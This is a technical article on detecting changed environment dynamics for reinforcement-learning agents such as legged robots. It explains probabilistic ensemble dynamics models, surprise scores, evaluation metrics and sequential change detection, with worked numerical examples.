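# Detecting changed environment dynamics with learned probabilistic models

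## What a dynamics model predicts and how its errors raise an alarm

Dynamics-shift detection means noticing, while a trained agent is running, that its environment no longer responds to its actions as it did during training. Most of these agents are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Training often happens in a simulator. The real machine's friction, loads and motor strengths then differ from the simulated ones, or change later through wear and weather. One family of detectors learns to predict the result of each action and measures the prediction error. Much of the literature classifies the problem as "out-of-distribution detection", where out-of-distribution means unlike the training data.

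A walking controller that works well on one floor can fail on another. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026), Naik, Wu and colleagues trained two controllers for a four-legged robot in simulation, one only on a floor with a friction coefficient of 1.0 and the other on floors with coefficients between 0.6 and 1.0. They then tested both on a real robot, on carpet and on a wet vinyl sheet that stood in for ice. The two were hard to tell apart on carpet. On the vinyl, the robot slipped and fell in three of ten trials with the fixed-friction controller and in none of ten with the other, which is weak evidence that varying the friction in training prevents falls. A soft floor can also make a controller fail. In *Robust Humanoid Walking on Compliant and Uneven Terrain with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a humanoid robot whose controller had trained only on a rigid floor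 managed no more than a few steps on a soft mat in all five trials.

Such a controller gives no warning. The one on the four-legged robot takes in 45 numbers, including the torso's rotation rate, the direction of gravity, the joint angles and speeds, and the commanded velocity, and outputs twelve target joint angles. None of the listed inputs measures friction and no output indicates uncertainty, so on wet vinyl the robot receives twelve joint angles as usual. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023) write that learned controllers in general tend to produce unpredictable outputs far from their training conditions, "without signalizing any uncertainty". Good behaviour on carpet is not a reliable sign either, since the controller that later fell had looked fine there.

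### States, actions and transitions

The state $s_t$ describes the agent and its surroundings at time step $t$. For the robot, it includes the joint angles, the joint speeds and the tilt of the torso. The action $a_t$ is what the agent does at that step, here the twelve target angles. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the rule that picks actions from states, so the robot's controller is a policy. A transition $(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ is one step of interaction. The transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability of each possible next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. Together with a reward function and a discount on later rewards, these states, actions and transition probabilities form a Markov decision process, the standard formal description of these tasks. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

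Friction is part of the transition function. When the robot pushes off, its posture and command can be the same on vinyl as on carpet, and only the next state differs. For this reason, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) examine transitions in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, whereas a detector for still images would examine one input at a time.

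A dynamics model is a learned approximation of the transition function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) used such models to plan actions, and Haider and colleagues reused much of that design for detection. The model takes a state and an action as input, and training on recorded transitions adjusts it until it gives high probability to the next states in the record. A probabilistic model outputs a distribution, typically a mean and a variance for each state variable, instead of the single prediction that a deterministic model outputs.

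How surprising a prediction error is depends on the variance the model predicted. Suppose the robot pushes off and the model predicts a forward speed of 0.52 metres per second at the next step, with a standard deviation of 0.01. On wet vinyl the foot slides and the speed is 0.45. The residual (observed minus predicted value) is −0.07, or seven standard deviations below the prediction. If the model had predicted a standard deviation of 0.07, the same residual would be unremarkable. A surprise score reduces this comparison to one number that grows as the observed transition becomes less likely under the model. The formula varies between detectors.

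### The detection pipeline

In the procedure Haider and colleagues describe, the experimenter first runs the finished policy in the undisturbed environment and records every transition. These nominal runs are the only data the method needs. Most of them are used to fit the dynamics model. The model then scores transitions from the held-out runs, and the experimenter picks a threshold that separates ordinary scores from suspicious ones. In deployment, the model predicts the next state at every step, the robot acts, and the detector labels the transition anomalous if its score reaches the threshold. In their experiments, Haider and colleagues recorded 50 episodes per task and kept five for setting the threshold.

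The threshold is set on held-out runs because a model's residuals are smaller on its training data than on fresh runs. A threshold taken from the training residuals would be too low and would raise alarms during normal walking. Mittag and colleagues go further and collect four separate sets of nominal runs for each policy: 30 episodes to fit the detector, 20 to learn how its score normally varies over an episode, 20 to set the threshold and 20 for testing.

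The method uses no examples of changed dynamics, such as a wet floor, before deployment. This is its main attraction, because nobody has to list in advance what might go wrong. But it also means the experimenter has to set the alarm threshold without having seen the changes it must catch. Most of the rules in use are simple. Mittag and colleagues take the 95th percentile of the scores on nominal calibration runs. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2026) flags anything more than three standard deviations from a rolling mean. Other rules come with statistical guarantees on false alarms.

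The nominal runs also determine what the model can learn. They contain little besides the states that this policy visits, so coverage (the density of training data around a given state and action) is high along the usual gait and close to zero for a robot lying on its side.

An alarm is useful only if it triggers a response, such as switching to a fallback policy or asking a human operator to take over.

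### Faulty sensors, unfamiliar states and ordinary noise

A high score means that prediction and observation disagree, and a dynamics shift is only one possible cause. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021) presents a set of test environments that separates changes in the physics from sensor faults. The physical changes include wind and altered gravity, masses, lengths or engine power. The sensor faults include random noise, a reading stuck at zero, a reading multiplied by a constant, and a slow drift. If a robot's tilt sensor sticks at zero, the recorded next state no longer matches the prediction, so the score can jump even though the floor's grip hasn't changed. The policy also acts on the false reading, so the robot may stumble.

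Haider and colleagues define a change of dynamics as a change in the transition function. They therefore exclude observation noise but include a weakened motor, because the same command then leads to a different next state. Mittag and colleagues treat a stuck actuator the same way in their experiments. The detector's log contains the command but not the action the machine carried out, so a stuck actuator appears in the log as a change in how the environment responds to commands.

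Unfamiliar states are harder to classify. If the robot is on its back on a dry floor, the physics is the same as in training, but the nominal runs contain no similar states. Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) call this state-based out-of-distribution execution in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, and use "environment-based" for a changed transition function. They want a detector to catch both, and argue that earlier transition-based detectors miss the state-based kind.

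That seems too strong as a general claim, because the score depends on how the model extrapolates. If its predictions stay good in the new region, the score stays low and raises no alarm. Mittag and colleagues identify this gap and test a separate score for it, based on how far a state and action lie from the nominal ones. If the model extrapolates badly, the score may well rise although the environment hasn't changed. Even then, it may not rise. Chua and colleagues warn that a probabilistic network's variance takes arbitrary values on inputs unlike its training data, and a needlessly large variance makes a large error look ordinary.

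Predictions and observations disagree somewhat even in nominal runs, for two reasons. The first is aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the environment itself. When the robot walks on gravel, the same push from the same posture sends it to slightly different places depending on how the stones shift, and more data would not make the next step certain. A good model learns to predict a wide spread there. The second is epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the model due to a lack of data. If the nominal runs contain almost no backward walking, the model's predictions for a backward step are close to guesswork, and recording more backward steps would fix that. Chua and colleagues write that epistemic uncertainty should vanish in the limit of infinite data.

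The boundary depends partly on what the state includes. If a camera recorded the position of each stone in the gravel, the model could learn some of what otherwise looks random.

Epistemic uncertainty is more troublesome for an alarm than aleatoric uncertainty. A large residual can look the same whether the model never learned backward walking or the floor is wet. Mittag and colleagues therefore call a large residual ambiguous, and they add other causes that don't involve a change in dynamics: normal dynamics with several likely outcomes, a model with too little capacity, and actions whose consequences are hard to learn.

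### Measures of a detector's performance

Experimenters test a detector by disturbing the environment partway through an episode and comparing the scores of disturbed transitions with those of nominal ones. The most common summary is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of disturbed transitions that trigger an alarm against the share of nominal ones that do, at each alarm threshold. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen disturbed transition scores higher than a randomly chosen nominal one.

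The table compares each of four invented disturbed scores (0.6, 0.8, 1.3 and 2.1) with each of four invented nominal scores (0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9).

| Disturbed score | Above 0.2? | Above 0.4? | Above 0.5? | Above 0.9? | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | yes | yes | yes | no | 3 |
| 0.8 | yes | yes | yes | no | 3 |
| 1.3 | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4 |
| 2.1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4 |

The disturbed score is higher in 14 of the 16 pairs, so the AUROC is 14/16, or 0.875. A tie would count as half. Perfect separation gives 1, and uninformative scores give 0.5 on average. Only the order of the scores matters, so AUROC can compare detectors whose scores are on different scales, but a good AUROC doesn't show that anyone has found a usable threshold.

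Danesh and Fern define the false-alarm rate as the fraction of nominal time steps at which the detector raises an alarm. With a threshold of 1.0, the example has no false alarms but catches only two of the four disturbed transitions. Even a low rate can produce many false alarms, because the detector makes a decision at every step. The real model car in Domberg and Schildbach's experiments ran at 20 steps per second, or 1,200 a minute, so a 1% false-alarm rate would mean about twelve false alarms a minute.

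To compare detectors at the same sensitivity, researchers report the false-alarm rate at 95% detection. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a benchmark for detectors of this kind, takes the highest threshold that still catches at least 95% of the disturbed scores and measures the share of nominal scores above it. With only four disturbed scores, the threshold has to catch all of them, so it is 0.6. Of the four nominal scores, only 0.9 is above the threshold, so 25% of normal steps would set off the alarm, even though the AUROC is a fairly high 0.875. An uninformative detector would have a false-alarm rate of about 95%. The measure is suited to testing only, because setting the threshold requires disturbed data that an operator in the field does not have.

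All of this depends on which transitions count as disturbed, and the usual convention is to count every step after the change begins. Naik and colleagues' trials included rest periods between commands. A robot standing still on wet vinyl produces much the same transitions as one standing on carpet, so even a perfect dynamics model would have little to detect at some of the steps labelled disturbed.

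Detection delay is the number of steps from the onset of the change to the first alarm after it. If no alarm comes, the OOD-RL-Bench experiments record the delay as the number of steps left in the episode, which was 334. A detector can have high ranking quality, as measured by AUROC, and still have a long delay. Of the eight detectors tested, the one with the highest average AUROC also had the longest average delay, because its threshold was the highest score seen on held-out nominal data and many clearly elevated scores fell below it.

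Danesh and Fern use the cumulative sum method, which raises alarms based on accumulated evidence rather than single scores. It keeps a running total $g_t = \max(0,\, g_{t-1} + e_t - \nu - k)$, where $e_t$ is the score at step $t$, $\nu$ is the score's nominal mean, and $k$ is a small slack. An alarm is triggered when the total passes a threshold. A slightly slippery floor can therefore set off the alarm after many footfalls even if no single score stands out, while the effect of one moderately high score on a dry floor disappears over the following steps.

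## Turning one transition into a score

Many of these detectors use a neural network as the dynamics model. For each state variable, the network outputs a mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, which define a Gaussian distribution over the variable's next value. Suppose the network predicts that a robot's forward velocity after its next step will be 1.00 metres per second, with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.05. If the observed velocity is 1.15, the residual is 0.15, or three standard deviations. At least five scores in the literature turn a transition like this into a single number, and one of them does not depend on the observed velocity.

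### Predicting a mean and a variance

Training adjusts the network to minimise the negative log-likelihood of the recorded next values. For one variable with recorded next value $s'$, this loss is

$$-\log p(s' \mid s, a) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2 + \frac{(s' - \mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\log 2\pi .$$

The likelihood $p$ is the height of the bell curve at the observed value. Predicting a huge variance everywhere would shrink the squared-error term but increase the $\log \sigma^2$ term. For a given residual, the sum is smallest when $\sigma^2$ equals the squared residual, so over many similar transitions the best variance is their average squared residual. If the root-mean-square residual is 0.05, the average loss is −1.58 for a predicted standard deviation of 0.05, −0.45 for one five times too large (0.25), and 8.8 for one five times too small (0.01).

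*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) compared this way of learning a variance with the common shortcut of training several networks on squared error alone and treating the spread of their predictions as the uncertainty. The learned variance gave better uncertainty estimates on 20 noisy points from a cubic curve.

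Lakshminarayanan and colleagues pass the variance output through a function that keeps it positive, then add a minimum of about one millionth. Chua and colleagues warn that the predicted variance can be arbitrary on unfamiliar inputs, because no term in the loss controls it away from the training data. They occasionally saw it collapse towards zero or grow towards infinity. If the predicted standard deviation collapsed from 0.05 to 0.005, the residual of 0.15 would count as 30 standard deviations instead of 3. Chua and colleagues therefore keep the predicted variances between the lowest and highest values found on the training data. They also train the network to predict the change in state instead of the next state, and they feed in angles as sines and cosines so that 359° and 1° count as neighbours.

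Training can go wrong on the nominal data as well. *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022) shows that gradient-based training on this loss can settle on very poor but stable estimates. The gradient with respect to the mean is $(\mu - s')/\sigma^2$, which suggests one way this could happen. Once the network predicts a large variance somewhere, corrections to the mean become weak there, so a bad mean and a large variance can persist together. A real shift there would then look like ordinary noise to a detector. Seitzer and colleagues reweight the loss, which largely removes the problem in their synthetic example.

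A Gaussian has one peak, and Chua and colleagues call it a reasonable choice if the system's randomness also has one peak. A foot that either grips or slides produces two peaks, and the network may place its mean between them, where the robot almost never ends up. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggest mixtures of Gaussians or heavier-tailed distributions for such cases. Danesh and Fern's detector predicts quantiles instead, and some detectors for camera images score a compressed internal state.

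### Training an ensemble

A single network's variance covers only aleatoric uncertainty. To capture epistemic uncertainty, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues train several networks separately, five by default, and combine them into a deep ensemble. Each network starts from different random weights and goes through the data in a different order. The networks make nearly the same predictions where data are plentiful but extrapolate differently where data are sparse. Chua and colleagues illustrate this by fitting two networks to 2,000 noisy points from a sine curve, with a gap in the middle. The networks agree near the data and tend to disagree far from it.

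Chua and colleagues add variety by bootstrapping. They train each network on its own data set of $N$ transitions, drawn at random with replacement from the $N$ recorded ones. The chance that a given transition is drawn at least once is $1 - (1 - 1/N)^N$, or about 63% for large $N$. For example, Haider and colleagues use 45 training episodes of 1,000 steps for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Each bootstrapped network would see about 28,000 distinct transitions out of those 45,000.

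It is unclear whether the extra variety from bootstrapping is worth the lost data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, who were not modelling robot dynamics, found that bootstrapping made their results worse, so they trained every network on the full data set. Haider and colleagues follow Chua and colleagues and use five bootstrapped networks. Accurate networks probably matter more for a detector that scores residuals, but variety may matter more if the detector scores disagreement between the networks.

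Chua and colleagues' planning method, PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), simulates many candidate action sequences, carries out the first action of the best one and then plans again. Model errors can compound over the simulated steps. Haider and colleagues point out that detection avoids this problem because it predicts only one step at a time. They call their version the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM).

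To get a single prediction from an ensemble of $M$ networks, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues average the members' Gaussians with equal weights. If member $m$ predicts mean $\mu_m$ and variance $\sigma_m^2$, and $\bar\mu$ is the average of the means, the combined variance is

$$\sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma_m^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} (\mu_m - \bar\mu)^2 .$$

Suppose the five networks predict mean velocities of 0.99, 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 and 1.01, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. The average of their variances, 0.0025, estimates the aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of their means, 0.00004, estimates the epistemic uncertainty. So nearly all of the predicted spread is noise in the environment, as expected for a state and action with high coverage.

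### Scores that use the observed next state

The simplest score is the squared residual, which is $(1.15 - 1.00)^2 = 0.0225$ in the example. With several state variables, experimenters usually average the squared residuals. This score doesn't need a predicted variance, so a deterministic network is enough. But it doesn't account for the predicted spread of outcomes, and it depends on units. Unless the experimenter rescales the variables, a joint speed that varies by tens of radians per second will contribute far more to the score than a tilt angle that varies by tenths of a radian.

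Dividing by the predicted variance solves both problems and gives a standardised squared residual, here $3^2 = 9$. In OOD-RL-Bench, Mittag and colleagues include a related score, the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a state or transition lies from the nominal average, scaled by the nominal covariance. This form uses no dynamics model, so the expected spread is the same at every state.

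The negative log-likelihood can also serve as a score after training. For the example it is

$$\log 0.05 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 3^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\log 2\pi \approx -3.00 + 4.50 + 0.92 = 2.42 .$$

A perfect prediction would have scored −2.08. Negative values are possible because $p$ is a density and can exceed 1 when the bell curve is narrow. Scores are awkward to compare across states because they depend on the predicted standard deviation. On gravel, where the model correctly predicts a standard deviation of 0.5, even a transition exactly at the predicted mean scores 0.23. On a smooth floor with a standard deviation of 0.05, a residual of two standard deviations scores only −0.08. An unremarkable step on gravel therefore ranks above a somewhat unusual step on the smooth floor.

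The tail probability avoids this bias. It is the probability, under the model, of a residual at least as large as the observed one:

$$p_{\text{tail}} = 2\left(1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{|s' - \mu|}{\sigma}\right)\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. Three standard deviations give 0.0027, whatever the terrain. A small probability means a large surprise, so a detector uses $1 - p_{\text{tail}}$ or $-\log p_{\text{tail}}$ as the score. Even with a perfect model, one nominal transition in 370 has a residual this large.

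Haider and colleagues use none of these as their main score. They draw 200 possible next states from each of the five networks, compute the squared error between each of the 1,000 samples and the observed next state, and keep the smallest:

$$h = \min_{m,k}\; \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \left(\hat{s}^{(m,k)}_i - s'_i\right)^2 ,$$

where $\hat{s}^{(m,k)}$ is sample $k$ from network $m$ and $d$ is the number of state variables. They reason that one correct prediction should be enough to call a transition normal. Averaging the 1,000 errors would be less forgiving. In the velocity example, the average comes to about 0.025, the squared residual plus the predicted variance, so noisy terrain would raise the score even without a shift. The smallest error is much lower. A few of the 1,000 samples typically land near 1.15, the closest of them about 0.004 away, which makes the score roughly 0.00001.

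### Ensemble disagreement

Disagreement is the spread of the members' means,

$$D(s, a) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \left\lVert \mu_m(s,a) - \bar\mu(s,a) \right\rVert^2 .$$

The variance of the five velocity predictions is 0.00004, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.006 metres per second. The calculation does not use the observed velocity of 1.15.

This was an advantage in work that used the measure for exploration. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, reward an agent for choosing actions whose outcomes its models disagree about, so that it seeks out what it has yet to learn. They stress that the reward doesn't depend on the next state, so they can compute it without carrying out the action. The reward also keeps the agent from getting stuck watching something random, such as a screen of static. The prediction error on static stays high,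 but with enough data all the networks learn to predict the average picture and their disagreement falls. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) also relies on disagreement shrinking as the agent collects data.

The same property is a serious limitation for detecting a dynamics shift. The table gives each score for three possible outcomes of the same state and action. The sampled errors are typical values because they vary between sets of samples.

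| Score | Observed 1.00 | Observed 1.15 | Observed 1.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared residual | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.16 |
| Negative log-likelihood | −2.08 | 2.42 | 29.9 |
| Two-sided tail probability | 1 | 0.0027 | $1 \times 10^{-15}$ |
| Smallest sampled error | $2 \times 10^{-9}$ | $1 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.06 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.00004 | 0.00004 | 0.00004 |

At a well-covered state and action, disagreement between ensemble members cannot detect a shift of any size. Even an error of eight standard deviations leaves it unchanged. More training data wouldn't help, because it would bring the members' means even closer together.

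Ensemble disagreement can still rise later if the changed physics carries the robot into states that the nominal runs seldom visited. Mittag and colleagues write that ensemble members often disagree more in regions with little training data or shifted dynamics. Under the formula, shifted dynamics can increase disagreement only indirectly, through the states and actions that follow the shift. Disagreement may well increase if the robot stumbles on a wet floor and ends up in an unfamiliar posture, but it probably won't if the policy compensates for the lost grip and keeps to its usual gait.

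Haider and colleagues tested a similar score, the variance over all sampled predictions, and it did worse than the scores that use the observed next state. They suspect that the members make similar, overconfident errors in anomalous states. That may be part of the reason, but their score also leaves out the observed next state. The variance can be low at a familiar state without the model being overconfident, because the prediction was right for the environment in which the model was trained.

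### Likelihood with many state variables

Likelihoods can be misleading when a state has many variables, as a robot's does. Suppose there are 100 independent variables and each residual is measured in its own standard deviations. If the model is correct, each squared residual averages 1, so the sum of squares averages 100 and the observed state lies about $\sqrt{100} = 10$ standard deviations from the predicted one. This distance varies little, because the sum of squares follows a chi-square distribution with 100 degrees of freedom, which puts 99% of distances between about 8.2 and 11.8. In simulations of 10,000 draws, a case study by Bob Carpenter (2017) for the statistical software project Stan found median distances of 9.5 in 90 dimensions and 11.3 in 128.

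Nearly all nominal transitions therefore fall in a thin shell around the prediction, even though the density is highest at the centre. The region near the centre has so little volume that samples almost never land there, because all 100 residuals would have to be small at once. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) notes that the log density at the mean exceeds that of most genuine samples by an amount proportional to the dimension. With 100 variables the gap is about 50, so an ordinary transition has a density about $10^{22}$ times lower than one that matches the prediction exactly. If density were used to measure normality, ordinary transitions would look highly abnormal.

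Haider and colleagues cite this mismatch to explain why sampling did better than the density and tail-probability scores in their tests, but it can't be the whole explanation. The shell adds roughly the same 50 to the negative log-likelihood of every nominal transition, and a threshold set on held-out nominal runs already includes that amount. A constant offset also doesn't change the order of the scores, so it doesn't affect the AUROC.

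Adding up many variables does affect the order, because ordinary variation in the others can hide a change in one. The negative log-likelihood of a nominal transition has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{d/2}$, which is 0.7 for one variable and 7.1 for 100. The velocity residual of three standard deviations contributes 4.5, compared with 0.5 for an average residual, and this increase of 4 is much harder to notice with 100 variables than with one. The tail probability has the same problem. If the other 99 residuals are ordinary, the chance of a sum of squares at least this large is about 0.27, compared with 0.0027 for the velocity alone. Testing each variable separately would cause frequent false alarms, since about 24% of nominal transitions would have at least one of the 100 residuals beyond three standard deviations.

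Small errors in the predicted variances also add up. Suppose every predicted standard deviation is 30% too small. This raises the average negative log-likelihood by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{0.7^2} - 1\right) + \log 0.7 \approx 0.16$$

per variable, which is hard to notice next to a fluctuation of 0.7. Over 100 variables the total is 16, more than twice the ordinary fluctuation of 7.1 and four times the effect of the velocity residual. The error grows in proportion to $d$, whereas the fluctuation grows only with $\sqrt{d}$. A threshold could absorb the error if it were the same everywhere. More likely, the variances are accurate in some phases of the gait and too small in others, and then nominal transitions from the poorly modelled phases outrank real shifts. Haider and colleagues' tasks have between 5 and 23 state variables, so the problem is milder there, but with 23 variables the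 same 30% error adds 3.8 against a fluctuation of 3.4.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, propose a different use of the likelihood. They were dealing with image models that gave photographs of house numbers a higher likelihood than the photographs of animals and vehicles on which the models had trained. Their test compares the negative log-likelihood with its expected value under the model, the entropy, and flags a large difference in either direction. *SCOPED* (2025), a detector based on diffusion models, uses the same idea and describes the Gaussian shell as the set of points where the two are equal. For a Gaussian prediction, the difference simplifies to

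$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left| \, d - \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{(s'_i - \mu_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2} \right| ,$$

which is $\tfrac{1}{2}|1 - 9| = 4$ in the velocity example. The $\log \sigma^2$ terms cancel, so gravel no longer scores higher than a smooth floor merely for being noisy.

Because the test works in both directions, it could detect a shift that makes the environment more predictable. If the gravel freezes solid, the residuals may shrink well below the predicted spread. Squared residuals and negative log-likelihoods would then fall, and an alarm that responds only to high scores would not trigger. But the typicality score depends on accurate variances even more than the likelihood does, because the $\log \sigma^2$ terms no longer offset part of the error. With 100 variables and standard deviations 30% too small, a typical nominal transition would score about 52.

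### What the smallest sampled error changes

The smallest sampled error is less sensitive to predicted variances that are too small, because it involves neither a density nor a division by the variance. If a network predicts a standard deviation of 0.005 where the true one is 0.05, and an ordinary residual of 0.05 occurs, the negative log-likelihood rises to about 46. The samples cluster tightly around the predicted mean, and the smallest error stays below the squared residual of 0.0025. As the predicted variance shrinks further, this error levels off near the squared residual.

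Haider and colleagues describe their score as an empirical measure of the distance to the typical set, the shell where nominal samples lie, but this description is loose. With 100 variables and 1,000 samples, an observation exactly at the predicted mean would be about 8 standard deviations from the nearest sample, and an ordinary nominal observation about 11. Their distances to the shell would be about 10 and 0, respectively. An observation that matches the prediction perfectly therefore still gets the most normal score, and the method wouldn't flag the frozen gravel.

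Taking the minimum can also hide a shift. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that with enough samples, some sample will land close to almost any observation, and the score will approach zero even for anomalies. They didn't see this with 200 samples per network, which they consider few for the number of state variables in their tasks. With a single variable, 1,000 samples are enough to cause the problem. The velocity of 1.15 lies within the cloud of samples and scores close to zero, while 1.40 lies well outside and scores about 0.06. The three outcomes in the table keep their order, but the score is nearly flat inside the cloud and climbs steeply only outside it.

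One badly fitted network can have a similar effect. If one of the five networks predicted a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 0.05, its 200 samples would spread over roughly two metres per second. The nearest sample would typically lie within a few thousandths of 1.40, and the score for that outcome would drop from 0.06 to about 0.00001, even though the other four networks had predicted it accurately and confidently. This is less of a danger with many variables, because a scattered sample would have to match the observation in all of them at once. Chua and colleagues' limits on the predicted variance offer some protection, provided that the largest variance in the training data isn't too large.

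## How much a change in mass, friction or motor strength should show

A change in a robot's physics can be too small to notice in one transition but obvious over a few hundred. The number of transitions a detector needs depends on how far the change moves the next state compared with the ordinary noise. For a simple system, a few lines of arithmetic are enough to estimate the best performance a detector could achieve.

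### Evidence per transition

Suppose the next value $s'$ of one state variable follows a Gaussian with mean $\mu_0$ in the nominal environment and mean $\mu_1$ in the changed one, with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in both. The log-likelihood ratio measures how strongly one observation favours the changed environment:

$$\ell = \log\frac{p_1(s')}{p_0(s')} = \frac{(s'-\mu_0)^2-(s'-\mu_1)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

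If the environment has changed, then $s' = \mu_1 + \varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ averages zero. Writing $\delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$ for the shift in the mean gives

$$\ell = \frac{(\delta+\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{\delta^2}{2\sigma^2}+\frac{\delta\,\varepsilon}{\sigma^2}.$$

The last term averages zero, so the expected evidence per transition is

$$D = \frac{\delta^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

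$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two Gaussians. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, define this divergence for any two densities as $\int p_1 \log(p_1/p_0)$, the average log-likelihood ratio when the observations come from $p_1$. *Sequential multiple testing with multiple hypotheses and prior information* (2026) uses the same Gaussian formula with $\sigma = 1$. In the nominal environment the average log-likelihood ratio is $-D$, so evidence accumulates against a change. Doubling the shift quadruples $D$, and doubling the noise standard deviation $\sigma$ cuts it to a quarter.

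$D$ is also how much the shift raises the average negative log-likelihood under the nominal model. For one variable, this score fluctuates by about 0.7 from step to step even without a shift, so a $D$ of 0.1 is too small to detect from a single transition.

Successive transitions are not independent, because each starts where the last one ended. Xie and colleagues handle dependent data by conditioning each ratio on the earlier observations. In a Markov environment, the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the log-ratios of successive transitions can be added.

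### A block on a level surface

A motor pushes a block of mass $m$ forward with force $F$ over a surface with friction coefficient $c$. While the block slides forward, its velocity changes in each step of length $\Delta t$ according to

$$v_{t+1} = v_t + \Delta t\left(\frac{F}{m} - c\,g\right) + \varepsilon_t ,$$

where $g = 9.81$ m/s² is the acceleration due to gravity. Let the force be 10 N, the mass 2 kg, the friction coefficient 0.2, the step 0.05 s and the noise 0.05 m/s. The push contributes an acceleration of 5 m/s² and friction takes away 1.96, so the block gains about 0.15 m/s per step.

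With 10% more mass, the push contributes only 4.55 m/s², which lowers the next velocity by $0.05 \times 0.455 = 0.023$ m/s. The table gives the same calculation for 10% more friction and 10% less motor force. The last column gives the number of steps needed for the expected evidence to reach $\log 1000 \approx 6.9$, which means the data are 1,000 times more likely under the changed environment than under the nominal one.

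| Change | Shift in next velocity (m/s) | Expected evidence per step | Steps to a likelihood ratio of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% more mass | −0.023 | 0.103 | 67 |
| 10% more friction | −0.010 | 0.019 | 359 |
| 10% less motor force | −0.025 | 0.125 | 55 |

At 20 steps per second, the changes in mass, friction and motor strength take about 3.3, 18 and 2.8 seconds to detect. Friction takes much longer because it contributes less than half as much acceleration as the push, and the evidence depends on the square of the shift.

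These are averages, and individual runs vary a lot. For the mass change, the accumulated log-ratio after 67 steps has a mean of 6.9 and a standard deviation of 3.7, so the likelihood ratio is still below 1,000 in about half of runs.

The same arithmetic limits how quickly a change can be detected. If the cumulative sum method adds up log-likelihood ratios, a threshold of $|\log\alpha|$ limits false alarms to at most a fraction $\alpha$ of steps, as Xie and colleagues explain. As $\alpha$ shrinks, the average delay approaches $|\log\alpha|/D$, and to first order no other detector with the same false-alarm limit has a shorter one. In their example with a shift of 0.75 standard deviations, the delay grows with $|\log\alpha|$ at about the predicted rate.

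For the block, a threshold of $\log 1000$ would allow up to one false alarm per 1,000 steps, or one every 50 seconds, which is too many for most machines. Limiting false alarms to one a day means setting $\alpha$ to about one in 1.7 million. This only about doubles the expected delay in detecting the mass change, from 67 to 139 steps.

The formula is less reliable at low thresholds. Xie and colleagues plot one sample run with a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, too small to see by eye. With a threshold of 2, the alarm comes 60 observations after the change, while the formula gives a delay of 400. Lowering the threshold to 1 would have caused a false alarm at observation 112, before the change at 500.

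### The cost of not knowing the alternative

All these delays assume that the designer knows exactly what the changed environment will be like. Usually the designer has to guess. If the detector assumes a shift of $a$ and the true shift is $\delta$, the average evidence per step becomes

$$\frac{a\,\delta - a^2/2}{\sigma^2},$$

which is negative whenever the true shift is less than half the assumed one. A detector tuned to 10% more mass therefore gets −0.014 per step from 10% more friction. Its total tends to fall after the friction change, although the block really is slower than predicted. The opposite mistake is much less costly: a detector tuned to the friction change needs about 99 steps to catch the mass change, compared with 67 for the right tuning. *Nearly second-order asymptotic optimality of sequential change-point detection with one-sample updates* (2017) also warns of severe losses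 when the assumed parameter is far from the true one. It seems sensible to tune for the smallest shift worth catching, and to keep a separate total for each direction, because a lighter load makes the block faster than predicted.

Another option is to estimate the alternative from the data. The generalised likelihood ratio method finds the change that best fits the observations since each possible onset, and uses the largest resulting ratio. Xie and colleagues note that the method generally can't update its total step by step, so it needs a lot of computation, and practical versions look back over a limited window. Having to estimate the alternative also delays detection. In a simulated example with one unknown parameter, *E-detectors* (2022) reports a worst average delay of 91 steps for a detector given the alternative and 124 for the generalised likelihood ratio. A robot's dynamics can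 change in far more ways than one parameter allows, so the extra delay there is probably larger.

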